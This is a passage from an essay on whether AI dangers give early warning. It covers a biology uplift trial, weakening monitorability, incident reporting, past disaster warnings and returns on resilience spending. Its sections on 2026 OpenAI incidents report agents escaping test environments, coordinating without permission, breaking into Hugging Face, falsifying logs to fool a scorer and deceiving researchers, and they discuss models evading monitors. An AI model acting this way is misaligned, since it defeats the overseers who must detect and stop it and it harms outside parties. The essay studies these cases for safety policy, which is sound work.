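Some of the best evidence comes from biology. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Companies could previously cite poor scores on such benchmarks as evidence that a model was safe. Good scores did not prove that a model was dangerous, because a novice with expert advice may still be unable to do the laboratory work.

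In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran a randomised trial to test whether AI helps novices do laboratory work in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks resembled stages in making a virus but used low-risk materials. Half the participants could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Scientists judged the results without knowing who had used AI.

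Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). That difference is too small to be meaningful. But at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people got through with AI than without it. A later analysis estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

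Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without. So the benchmark scores seem to have been something of a false alarm, at least for novices using the models of that summer. One case can't establish a false-alarm rate for AI tests in general, but this one does show that a test can establish a minimum level of knowledge in a model without establishing a minimum level of harm that people can do with it.

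The trial is one of the few AI tests with published detection rates. Hong and colleagues calculate that, because so few people succeeded in either group, it had only about a 36 per cent chance of a statistically significant result if AI had doubled the odds of success, and 73 per cent if AI had tripled them. By the usual standard of significance, its false-alarm rate would be at most about 5 per cent. Suppose an official had thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the models doubled the odds. Based only on whether the result was significant, the official should have raised that estimate to 44 per cent after a positive finding, but lowered it only to about 7 per cent after the non-significant result the trial produced. By a standard sample-size calculation, the trial would have needed roughly 900 participants to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a doubling.

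The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. That is comparable to the cost of the leading biology benchmarks, one of which METR puts at $0.4 million and another at $2.9 million. In its post, METR recommends two such trials a year, which would cost about $3.8 million, far less than the extra £120 million Britain promised its testing institute. METR says the main obstacle is finding people who can run them.

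Time is a more serious problem, because companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out while the participants were in the laboratory, and the paper appeared in February 2026, almost eight months after the first session. By then companies had replaced the models it tested, and they have released newer ones since, so the result is a poor guide to how much today's models would help. METR's post suggests using trials to check the benchmarks, which evaluators can still run on every release. That is reasonable if a company can tighten its safeguards after release, but it doesn't work for open-weight models, which Bengio and colleagues estimate are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. The results of a trial on a closed model could easily arrive after an equally capable open-weight model is available for anyone to download.

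A slow study can still be useful if it reduces disagreement. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. The forecasters also judged that a future trial in which AI made novices five times as successful would be associated with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. In the hospital example, doubling the probability of an attack from 10 to 20 per cent would still leave it below the 25 per cent at which emergency repairs are justified, though cheaper precautions might be justified.

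### Monitoring gets harder

Once a model is in use, inside a company or outside it, warning depends on monitoring. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Developers commonly use one AI model to check another's actions, written reasoning, or both.

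*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. One is models' need to reason in writing, where a monitor can read it. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without any written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes; the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. In controlled tests, recent models were also better than earlier ones at avoiding detection when researchers instructed them to try.

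The institute still considers monitoring useful, particularly against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but it sees no sign that these trends will reverse on their own. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have reported declines in their newest models. Bengio and colleagues note that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations. Adding more AI monitors may help less than it seems to, because monitors with similar training may well miss the same things.

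So far, models that misbehaved have usually left plenty of evidence. Rein (2026) notes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that logs and written reasoning made recent incidents easier to spot. In an OpenAI case that Rein cites, the monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but about two and a half hours passed before anyone stopped the run. Most of the delay came after detection. However, the record leaves out any misbehaviour that nobody noticed, including any that an agent successfully concealed, so it probably makes monitoring look more reliable than it is.

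False alarms are also a bigger problem in monitoring than in testing, because agents do so much that is harmless. Suppose a company's agents do a million tasks a day and misbehave in ten of them. A monitor that caught 90 per cent of misbehaviour and wrongly flagged one harmless task in a thousand would produce nine true alarms and about a thousand false ones. Checking them all, at three minutes each, would take staff about 50 hours a day.

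Companies therefore have good reason to make monitors less sensitive, even though they will then miss more failures. AISI describes this trade-off in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It repeatedly revised its monitor for cheating in tests to reduce false alarms, and warns that the monitor may still miss some cases, so AISI's counts are lower bounds too.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have usually seen only what a company chose to show them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR would have access much like that of an employee. According to a Ukrainian report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic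 compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks.

The arrangement could improve warning by letting evaluators see problems during development, before there is a finished model to test. Outsiders may also find a warning from METR easier to believe, because METR is independent and Anthropic can't veto what it publishes. Anthropic can require METR to remove certain categories of information, such as customer data and details of how its models work, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

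METR used this access to assess how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators had found most informative, though METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold information that could help other developers, which is a plausible reason and may even be good for safety. But a minister who received such a warning would have to take METR's word for much of it, and both METR and Anthropic researchers were quite unsure how to interpret the evidence.

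Bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change what it does, whereas METR can only publish its findings. METR's access also depends on an agreement with Anthropic and covers only Anthropic's models. Embedded evaluators will probably detect more than outsiders with a few weeks' access, but mostly at the companies most willing to let them in.

### What incident reports miss

Incident reports can cover dangers that no one thought to test for, which is their main advantage over evaluations. Their main weakness is that a government learns of an incident only if someone notices it, it meets the legal definition, and the company reports it. For example, if developers notice 60 per cent of incidents, half of those meet the definition, and companies report 90 per cent of the incidents that meet it, the government learns of 27 per cent of all incidents.

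These figures are made up, but there is evidence of losses at each of the first two stages. Matias and Zhang (2026) report in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that soon after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, developers found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Pho reported that the break-in itself fell below California's reporting threshold. Ziosi and colleagues write that California still needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

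The laws also focus on the developers of the largest models. Matias and Zhang point out that by early 2026 people had deployed or downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools, and that half of the downloaded agents were meant to run in unconstrained environments. Many tools come from small developers, and people can run open models on their own computers, where no AI company monitors their use. If an agent caused trouble in a small accounting firm, there could be no one who had both the evidence and a duty to report it.

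Legal deadlines limit only how long a company can take to report an incident after discovering it. From January 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. Cutting a deadline from 15 days to three would bring a report forward by at most 12 days, however long the incident had gone unnoticed.

Public databases can collect press reports about any company's products, so their coverage is broader than that of a law about frontier models, but volunteers and journalists tend to learn of an incident after the harm is visible. The number of entries also doesn't measure how often AI fails, because it may rise when AI becomes more dangerous, when more people use it, or when newspapers become more interested. Databases are probably better for discovering that a kind of failure exists than for determining whether it is becoming more common.

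In at least one clear case, an incident report was accompanied by preventive steps. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its own computer security tests had gone outside their task and acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest tests of this kind, then tightened controls on internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. It resumed most testing around the beginning of October. Because of the pause, the government learned less about the most dangerous hacking abilities for several weeks.

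That case was unusually easy, since the organisation that found the problem could also fix it. Elsewhere the effect was slower. In September, amid alarm about several incidents, California's governor ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Neither step seems to have begun with a report filed under a legal duty. Outsiders would struggle to know if one had, because California collects reports confidentially and New York's will be exempt from its public records law, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes. Confidentiality may encourage companies to be frank, but it makes it hard to judge whether the reports are worth what they cost.

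### Which failures are likely to give warning

The chance of early warning seems to depend more on whether evaluators know what to look for and still have time to look than on how bad a failure would be. The table gives rough judgements for different kinds of failure.

| Failure | Chance of early warning | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A new closed model is much better at finding software flaws | High | Evaluators can demonstrate the skill before release |
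| A model helps novices make a biological weapon | Moderate, with many false alarms | Benchmarks are quick but can mislead; trials are slow |
| An agent misbehaves over many steps at a company that monitors it | Moderate to high, but often only minutes or hours ahead | Long tasks leave more evidence |
| Someone gives an open-weight model better tools or training | Low | Tests before release may not reveal what later changes can add |
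| An agent misbehaves quietly at a company that doesn't monitor it | Low | Nobody is looking |
| A model behaves well only when it recognises a test | Low, and probably falling | Good test results look the same either way |
| Many AI systems interact in a way nobody foresaw | Very low | Evaluators test models separately and for dangers they can name |

The high rating for software flaws helps explain why Anthropic could warn defenders months ahead in Project Glasswing. Engineers can also easily confirm that a flaw exists. The risk of biological misuse is harder to confirm because the most convincing test would be an actual attack, and every safer test leaves out part of what an attack would involve. Participants in Hong and colleagues' study, for example, didn't have to obtain their own materials or set up a laboratory.

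More money would improve some of these ratings. It could pay for larger trials, tests of open-weight models after deliberate retraining, and monitoring at organisations that have none. It would help less with models that recognise tests, because evaluators lack a reliable method as well as funds. However much a government spends on testing individual models, it may detect almost no unforeseen interactions before they cause a first incident.

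## Warnings that came too late or were not acted on

Better tests are worth little if nobody acts on the results in time. Nobody has measured the chance of a timely response (q in the warning formula) for AI, so the best evidence comes from older disasters and from a series of incidents at OpenAI in 2026. In most of these cases, people had enough time to respond but used it up confirming the danger, passing on the news or deciding what to do.

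### A pandemic, a famine and a flood

| Case | Signal | Confirmation | Decision | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 | 31 December 2019: Wuhan reports unexplained pneumonia | 7 January 2020: scientists identify a new coronavirus | 23 January: China closes Wuhan. 30 January: the World Health Organization (WHO) declares an international emergency | Already under way in Wuhan; severe in Europe from March |
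| Famine in Somalia | August 2010: forecasters expect drought | March 2011: monitors warn that famine is possible | 20 July 2011: the UN declares famine, and most of the money follows | Deaths peak between May and August 2011 |
| Flood in Germany's Ahr valley | 12 July 2021: the weather service warns of extreme rain | 14 July, 17:17: the state issues its highest flood warning | 14 July, 23:09: the district orders an evacuation | Evening of 14 July to the early hours of 15 July |

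The new coronavirus was already spreading in Wuhan when doctors noticed it, so no warning could have protected the whole city, but a faster response would still have prevented many infections. The government closed the city sixteen days after scientists identified the virus. At the growth rate Jin and colleagues estimated, infections would have multiplied almost ninetyfold in that time. Shengjie Lai and colleagues estimated in 2020 that China would have had 86 per cent fewer cases by the end of February if it had taken the same measures two weeks earlier, when scientists already knew what the virus was.

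Most of the delay in Wuhan came before the decision to close the city. Chinese officials didn't publicly confirm until 20 January that the virus spread from person to person, and they closed the city three days later. Before then, police had reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning his colleagues.

Other countries had more time. Britain ordered its first lockdown on 23 March, 53 days after the WHO declared an emergency, and an independent panel later described February 2020 as a lost month for much of the world. Taiwan began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December, a week before anyone had identified the virus, and recorded seven Covid-19 deaths in 2020. Taiwan had advantages Britain lacked, including recent experience of SARS, a related virus. But both governments could read the same reports from Wuhan, so they differed mostly in how they responded.

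In Somalia, famine monitors issued dozens of bulletins in the eleven months before the UN declared a famine. Donors generally accepted that the danger was real, but they had practical reasons to hesitate. The armed group al-Shabaab controlled much of the south and had expelled several aid agencies, and American counter-terrorism law made other agencies fear prosecution if supplies fell into the group's hands. The United States eased its rules only after the declaration, when deaths were at or near their peak. The famine killed about 258,000 people in all.

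In January 2017 the monitors warned of famine in Somalia again. This time donors gave hundreds of millions of dollars within months, and by mid-year aid agencies were reaching about three million people a month, many of them with cash or vouchers. The UN never had to declare a famine, though researchers estimate that the crisis still killed about 45,000 people. Agencies could reach more of the country than in 2011 and the government was stronger, so the two crises are not fully comparable. But the forecasts were good both times. The main differences were how easily money and food could reach people and how willing donors were to pay before they saw a famine.

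People had hours of warning rather than months before the Ahr flood, which killed at least 134 people in the valley. A committee of inquiry of the Rhineland-Palatinate parliament reconstructed the night in its 2024 report. By mid-afternoon, forecasters expected the river to rise above five metres at Altenahr, where the previous record was 3.7 metres. A lower forecast early in the evening caused confusion. The district government, which was running the disaster response, didn't order an evacuation until almost six hours after the state's highest warning, and the order covered only a strip 50 metres wide on each side of the river. At Sinzig, near the river's mouth, twelve residents of a home for disabled people drowned at about half past two in the morning, in a building well outside the strip. The water arrived there nine hours after the highest warning, and the staff would have needed perhaps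 an hour or two to move everyone.

Many residents never heard a warning, or heard one that they didn't take seriously enough. *Performance of the flood warning system in Germany in July 2021* (2023), by Annegret Thieken and colleagues, reports a survey of 1,315 people affected by the floods. In Rhineland-Palatinate, 29 per cent had received no warning. Of those who were warned across the two states surveyed, 85 per cent didn't expect very severe flooding, and 46 per cent said they hadn't known how to protect themselves. These figures suggest that only about one person in nine both received a warning and understood how bad the flood would be. The survey couldn't include people who had died, and because it was online, it probably missed many older people.

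### Four kinds of failure

Warnings like these fail in four main ways, and a funder would have to buy something different to fix each of them.

| Failure | Example | Spending that would have helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Too late for any response | Palu, Indonesia, 2018: a tsunami arrived within minutes of an earthquake | Standing protection, such as building away from the shore |
| Not believed | Much of Europe and America, February 2020 | Stronger evidence, and an agreement beforehand on how much evidence is enough |
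| Not delivered | Ahr valley, 2021 | Alerts to every phone, with clear instructions |
| No means to act | Somalia, 2011 | Money, supplies and legal permission, ready in advance |

In Palu, Indonesia, the authorities issued a tsunami warning about five minutes after the earthquake, when the first waves were already reaching the shore. A slightly faster warning system would have saved few people. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami reached the Indonesian island of Simeulue about eight minutes after the earthquake. Only seven of the island's roughly 78,000 people died, because islanders had passed down the story of an earlier tsunami and knew to run uphill after a long earthquake. Teaching people this costs very little and works even if the sirens fail.

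More spending on forecasts would have been nearly useless in Somalia, where the forecasters had been right for months. In the Ahr valley, some of the cheapest improvements were in getting warnings to people. In 2021, Germany had no system for sending an alert to every mobile phone in an area, and it introduced one in 2023. Spending on delivery counts as early warning because a warning has to reach the people at risk, but a funder who thinks of warning only as detection could easily leave it out.

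Officials who seem not to believe a warning may just be reluctant to act on it. The donors of 2011 mostly accepted the forecasts, and so would the minister in the hospital example whose department had to pay for all the repairs. Better evidence does little to make such people act. They need a prior agreement about who will pay and when, which triggers are meant to provide.

### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

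People may not believe a warning if earlier ones were wrong. Forecasters call this the "cry wolf" effect, after the fable that Roulston and Smith modelled. Yohei Sawada and colleagues simulated the effect for floods in *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness and the efficiency of flood early warning systems* (2022). In their model, a community's trust in warnings rises when a warning proves correct and falls when it doesn't, and its memory of floods fades over time. The less residents trust the warnings, the fewer of them prepare.

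In a simulation, Sawada and colleagues found that trust mattered more in a community protected by levees than in one that lived with frequent floods. People behind a levee seldom see a flood, so they have little besides past warnings to help them judge the next warning. Trust also mattered more as forecasts improved, because people lose more by ignoring accurate forecasts. Both results are relevant to AI, where serious failures are rare and evaluators hope to make their tests more accurate. But the researchers assumed that false alarms reduce trust, so their simulation can't show that this happens.

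The evidence from real warnings is mixed, and most of it concerns American tornadoes. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) that expected deaths from tornadoes were 12 to 29 per cent higher in areas where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher. Joseph Trainor and colleagues found in 2015 that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter. But JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues found no such relationship in 2019 when they surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, where about three-quarters of tornado warnings are false. Respondents thought warnings were more accurate than they were, and their beliefs were unrelated to the record in their county.

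The cry wolf effect is probably real among the general public, but it seems too weak and inconsistent to justify withholding a warning that is likely to be right. Including probabilities in warnings may also be an easier remedy than reducing false alarms. In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), participants followed advice more often and made better decisions when the forecast came with a probability, while a modest cut in false alarms made little difference.

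False alarms are likely to reduce responses more among people who see alarms every day. In a 1995 experiment, James Bliss and colleagues interrupted volunteers during a demanding task with alarms that were genuine 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time. About nine in ten volunteers responded at a rate that roughly matched the share of genuine alarms. Roulston and Smith assumed this relationship for simplicity. It fits an on-call engineer at an AI company better than a family in Alabama, because the engineer soon learns how often the monitor is wrong. A company that wants its staff to respond to every serious alarm therefore has to cut false alarms or remove the choice of whether to respond.

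### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI has published an unusually full account of what its staff knew before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The table combines dates from *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) and *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026).

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | Continued the work |
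| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity by agents | On-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation |
| 4 July | Heavy activity by agents put an internal service out of action | Rebuilt the service by 8 July and resumed testing |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing, because nobody at OpenAI knew |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion | Did not yet connect it with its own agents |
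| 19 July | A security alert flagged unusual activity | Began stopping the evaluation and investigating |
| 20–21 July | Investigators made the connection | Told Hugging Face and the public |

The observation in late May came about six weeks before the break-in, and the alert of 27 June two weeks before. Stopping an evaluation should take minutes or hours, so there was ample time to respond to either. The alert of 19 July came eight days too late for Hugging Face, though it let OpenAI stop an ongoing intrusion into its own systems.

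OpenAI's staff missed these chances for different reasons. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board that a colleague's team had seen in May. The staff who dealt with the June alert underestimated how serious it was. The security team responded quickly in July but mistakenly treated the outage as a fault in its infrastructure, and the agents regained access to the internet on the day the repairs were finished. OpenAI at first regarded even the break-in "primarily as a security issue" and only later as a case of models pursuing goals that nobody had given them.

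OpenAI itself concludes that some of the early signals should have led to an earlier response, though responding was harder at the time than it looks in hindsight, because a company that stopped work for every odd log entry would get little testing done. OpenAI already had part of the remedy in monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it hadn't applied them to these evaluations. According to OpenAI, the current version of this monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

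OpenAI has since invested in warning by requiring this monitoring for its more capable models. It has also changed how staff respond to the most severe alerts. They should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Staff now need a reason to continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop, and this makes it harder to dismiss a worrying alert just because the last ten were harmless.

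OpenAI did not promptly disclose some warnings. A swarm of its agents had hijacked a German wiki site earlier in the year in much the same way, and OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, according to Nolan (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* says OpenAI replied that it had considered the wiki incident similar to others it had already disclosed, and that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. Australian authorities learned in September that an OpenAI agent had got past restrictions on a health insurance statistics website in June, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen individual patients' records. Earlier disclosure might not have protected Hugging Face, but it would have given other companies and governments a reason to check their own systems while there was time. A duty to report near misses would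 be a small burden and is aimed at this failure to disclose.

### The September escape

OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks in late July and announced tighter security on 18 August. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that another agent got out of its test environment on 20 September. The agent was working on an information-search task and sent questions to a public chatbot, although it did not have permission to use the internet. Nobody has reported any damage from this.

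Detection worked far better than it had in the summer. In the case Rein cited, a monitor flagged the agent within 15 minutes, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. The automatic shutdown had failed, so someone had to stop the run by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). An instant alert would have shortened the episode by less than a tenth, while a regularly tested shutdown system could have eliminated nearly all of it. One of the world's richest technology companies lacked a reliable way to act on the warning, and no measure of its monitoring would have shown this.

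The larger decision, to pause training again, took longer. On 25 September, five days after the escape, OpenAI said that it had paused training, this time along with evaluations and other use of its most capable models with tools. It planned to abandon the training run of the model involved and start a new one. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops. The second pause suggests that OpenAI had become quicker to stop, but that the first pause hadn't fixed the problem.

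### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Three days later OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had expected to launch in October. Researchers had raised concerns during internal tests, and OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards, according to *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes in general terms how the model tried to deceive researchers and went beyond the tasks they gave it.

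This is the clearest case in 2026 of someone heeding a warning in time. The warning came from alignment tests, OpenAI acted on it before the planned release, and customers never used the model. The case supports the argument that q is high when the organisation that runs a test can also act on the result. OpenAI had to be willing to give up the revenue and attention from a major release, but it didn't need a repair team or a new law.

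OpenAI's decision to withhold the model is less reassuring about what companies will usually do. OpenAI made it two months after the Hugging Face break-in and days after its second pause, when releasing a model with known problems would have been unusually embarrassing. It had also released the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, while acknowledging that the model could at times try to evade human monitoring. The company evidently judged that the new model was worse, but it was applying its own standard. Withholding a model from customers also doesn't prevent harm from its use inside the company. OpenAI had never meant to release the model that drove the attack on Hugging Face.

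Nobody can know whether GPT-6.1 Astra would have caused a serious incident within a week or only annoyed its users. A sceptic can call the test result a false alarm, and nobody can prove otherwise. The same problem affects every warning that leads people to prevent the harm completely.

### The debate about warning shots

In discussions of AI, a warning shot is an incident that reveals a danger without causing a catastrophe. Mengesha notes that many researchers expect governments to accept costly safety measures only after one or more warning shots. If they are right, some investment in resilience could wait until a frightening but survivable event makes it politically possible.

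Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think it is unwise to rely on an AI disaster to serve as a warning. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that a superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, and its online supplement includes *Will there be warning shots?*. They expect a superintelligent system to avoid clumsy mistakes that would let people shut it down, so a disaster that served as a warning would almost certainly involve a weaker AI, and people could easily draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might say that the danger was misuse and that they needed to build better AI quickly to defend against pandemics.

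Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that a clear warning would lead to a sensible response. Before 2020, many experts worried that a laboratory accident could start a pandemic. Scientists still disagree about whether a laboratory leak caused Covid-19. Covid-19 drew the world's attention to pandemics, but research that makes viruses more dangerous continued largely unrestricted. The United States responded forcefully to the attacks of 11 September 2001, but part of its response was to overthrow the largely unrelated government of Iraq, which some officials had already wanted to do. On this account, a shock mostly helps people who already have a plan, whether or not the plan addresses the danger.

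They add that AI companies are badly placed to learn from their failures. When a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers understood their spacecraft well enough to work out the probable cause and redesign it. AI developers train their models rather than building them part by part, so when a model misbehaves, they tend to retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out why it happened. The public also gets used to each new kind of misbehaviour, because the first examples are feeble and people have lost interest by the time later ones appear.

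Events in 2026 support some of this. After the second pause, President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", although he had just agreed with President Xi to share information about AI dangers. Europe's rules may not even apply to the internal model that OpenAI blamed for the break-in, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). One of OpenAI's main public responses was Daybreak, a US$1 billion programme of subsidised AI tools and support for defenders. The programme may well be useful, but it is also close to the reaction that Yudkowsky and Soares predicted, in which people treat an AI failure as a reason to use more AI.

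But the break-in was a clearer warning than they expected. It happened outside the laboratory, no criminal was involved, and OpenAI admitted that its models had acted against its intentions. In response, OpenAI stopped training twice in three months, put its largest planned training run on hold and rewrote its rules for responding to alerts. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both called for the industry to slow down. It is hard to believe all of this would have happened without the incident. The US government responded much less than the companies did.

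The investigation also found causes that engineers could address. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking evaluation, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the attack. In later tests, the safeguards and instructions that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. These findings fall far short of NASA's understanding of a spacecraft, and they didn't prevent the September escape. Still, a developer who learns that impossible tasks encourage cheating can give models a way to stop and report that a task is impossible, and OpenAI says it is training its models to do that.

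The best reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is to accept their point about preparation. If a shock helps whoever has a plan ready, funders can pay for good plans in advance, so that a warning might lead to a useful response instead of panic or indifference. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that people should prepare, although the plan they want is to halt frontier AI development. Their argument counts against waiting for a disaster, but much less against paying for warnings that come with a planned response. It also strengthens the case for agreeing on that response before a crisis.

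Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, calls it a major warning shot and possibly the last clear one. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that 700 of them worked together on the attack. Some agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done, and about 7 per cent of the records that investigators examined contained disguised commands. These agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and Cotra thinks they could have hidden much more if they had been trying to fool people. If later agents do try to fool people, serious incidents could become harder to detect as they become more dangerous. Cotra predicts that agents will probably be able to operate secretly inside an AI company within six months. This is a personal judgement, and other experts may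 reasonably find it too pessimistic, but even a modest chance that it is right is a reason not to postpone spending on resilience until the next warning.

### Warnings that worked

All these cases make warnings look less useful than they are, because people rarely investigate or remember the warnings that worked. A warning that people acted on usually becomes well known only if the disaster happens anyway. In 1991, scientists monitoring Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines had about ten weeks between the first explosions and the main eruption, and the evacuations that followed their warnings saved at least 5,000 lives. In 2013, Indian officials moved about a million people before Cyclone Phailin struck the state of Odisha. A few dozen people died, compared with about 10,000 in a cyclone there in 1999. After the 1999 cyclone, the state had spent years building shelters and practising evacuations.

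If the harm had been prevented altogether, people would have even less to remember. The public knows about GPT-6.1 Astra because journalists heard about it. Developers may have delayed or retrained other models after worrying test results without telling anyone, and a hospital that patches a flaw the day it hears of it has no reason to announce the fix.

The public may greatly underestimate how often warnings work if it hears about more of the failures than the successes. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that officials act in time on 70 of every 100 serious warnings, and that the public hears about every failure but only one success in five. The public would then know of 30 failures and 14 successes, and would conclude that warnings work about 32% of the time. The true rate of 70% would make a much stronger case for spending on tests. The opposite error is also possible, since companies have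 good reasons to publicise the warnings they heeded and keep quiet about the rest.

A complete log of alerts would give a better estimate of q than any collection of famous cases. After the July break-in, METR proposed that AI companies systematically record incidents in which agents act against their developers' intentions and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If the companies also recorded false alerts and how long each response took, a funder could see after a year or two how often people acted in time and which step usually delayed them.

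## What resilience spending returns

The case for funding resilience first depends on how much harm a pound of protection prevents, and nobody has a reliable figure for AI. The best substitutes are estimates from natural disasters, because economists have estimated the cost of both protection and warning for floods, storms and earthquakes.

### Disaster protection in the United States

The National Institute of Building Sciences' *Mitigation Saves* (2020) reports benefit-cost ratios for measures that protect buildings. Each ratio is the losses a measure is expected to prevent divided by its cost. The ratios don't exactly match the amounts in the table because the institute rounded both.

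| Measure | Cost ($ billion) | Losses avoided ($ billion) | Ratio | Lowest and highest by hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting current building codes | 1 a year | 13 a year | 11 | River floods 6, earthquakes 12 |
| Building beyond the code | 4 a year | 16 a year | 4 | Earthquakes and wildfires 4, hurricane surges 7 |
| Retrofitting private buildings | 520 | 2,200 | 4 | Wildfires 2, earthquakes 13 |
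| Strengthening utilities and transport | 0.6 | 2.5 | 4 | Earthquakes 3, river floods 8 |
| Federal grants since 1995 | 27 | 160 | 6 | Earthquakes and wildfires 3, river floods 7 |

Building codes give the highest return, probably because builders can add strength cheaply during construction. Building to current codes costs only about 1 per cent more than building to those of 1990. Software may be similar, since a developer can usually prevent a flaw more cheaply than thousands of customers can patch it.

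Most of these savings are forecasts, based on losses that haven't happened yet. The institute also describes a Californian brewery that spent $11 million strengthening its buildings just before the 1994 Northridge earthquake and saved $2 billion. That is a return of about 180 to 1, but a benefit-cost ratio averages cases like this with those where the same work would save nothing because no earthquake came.

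Some of the return on protection depends on warning. Federal grants for wind protection, such as storm shutters and safe rooms, should save about $70 billion, $62 billion of it by preventing deaths, injuries and trauma. A safe room protects only the people who reach it in time, which usually requires a warning. The institute didn't estimate the value of warning systems, and it lists as an open question whether cutting their budgets makes sense.

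### Where the ratios for early warning come from

Advocates of early warning often quote a higher return. In *Adapt Now* (2019), the Global Commission on Adaptation claimed that warning systems save lives and assets worth at least ten times their cost. It also wrote that spending $800 million on these systems in developing countries would avoid losses of $3 billion to $16 billion a year. If the $800 million is also a yearly cost, the return is about 4 to 20 times the spending, so the commission's own figures don't support "at least ten".

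Other organisations have repeated the commission's numbers. The World Meteorological Organization's article *Invest in early warning to deliver climate adaptation* quotes the commission's range of 2 to 10, which covers resilience investments in general, not just early warning. CREWS, an initiative that supports warning systems in poorer countries, repeats the tenfold claim but also gives early warning a ratio of 4, which was the commission's figure for infrastructure.

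The likely origin is *A cost effective solution to reduce disaster losses in developing countries*, a 2012 paper in which the World Bank economist Hallegatte estimated what these countries would gain from weather services closer to Europe's. His basic cost was also $800 million a year, and he added up to $200 million for training. But none of his totals match the commission's $3 billion to $16 billion, so the connection is uncertain.

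| Yearly benefit in Hallegatte's estimate | $ billion | Return per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|
| Less damage to property | 0.3 to 2 | 0.3 to 2 |
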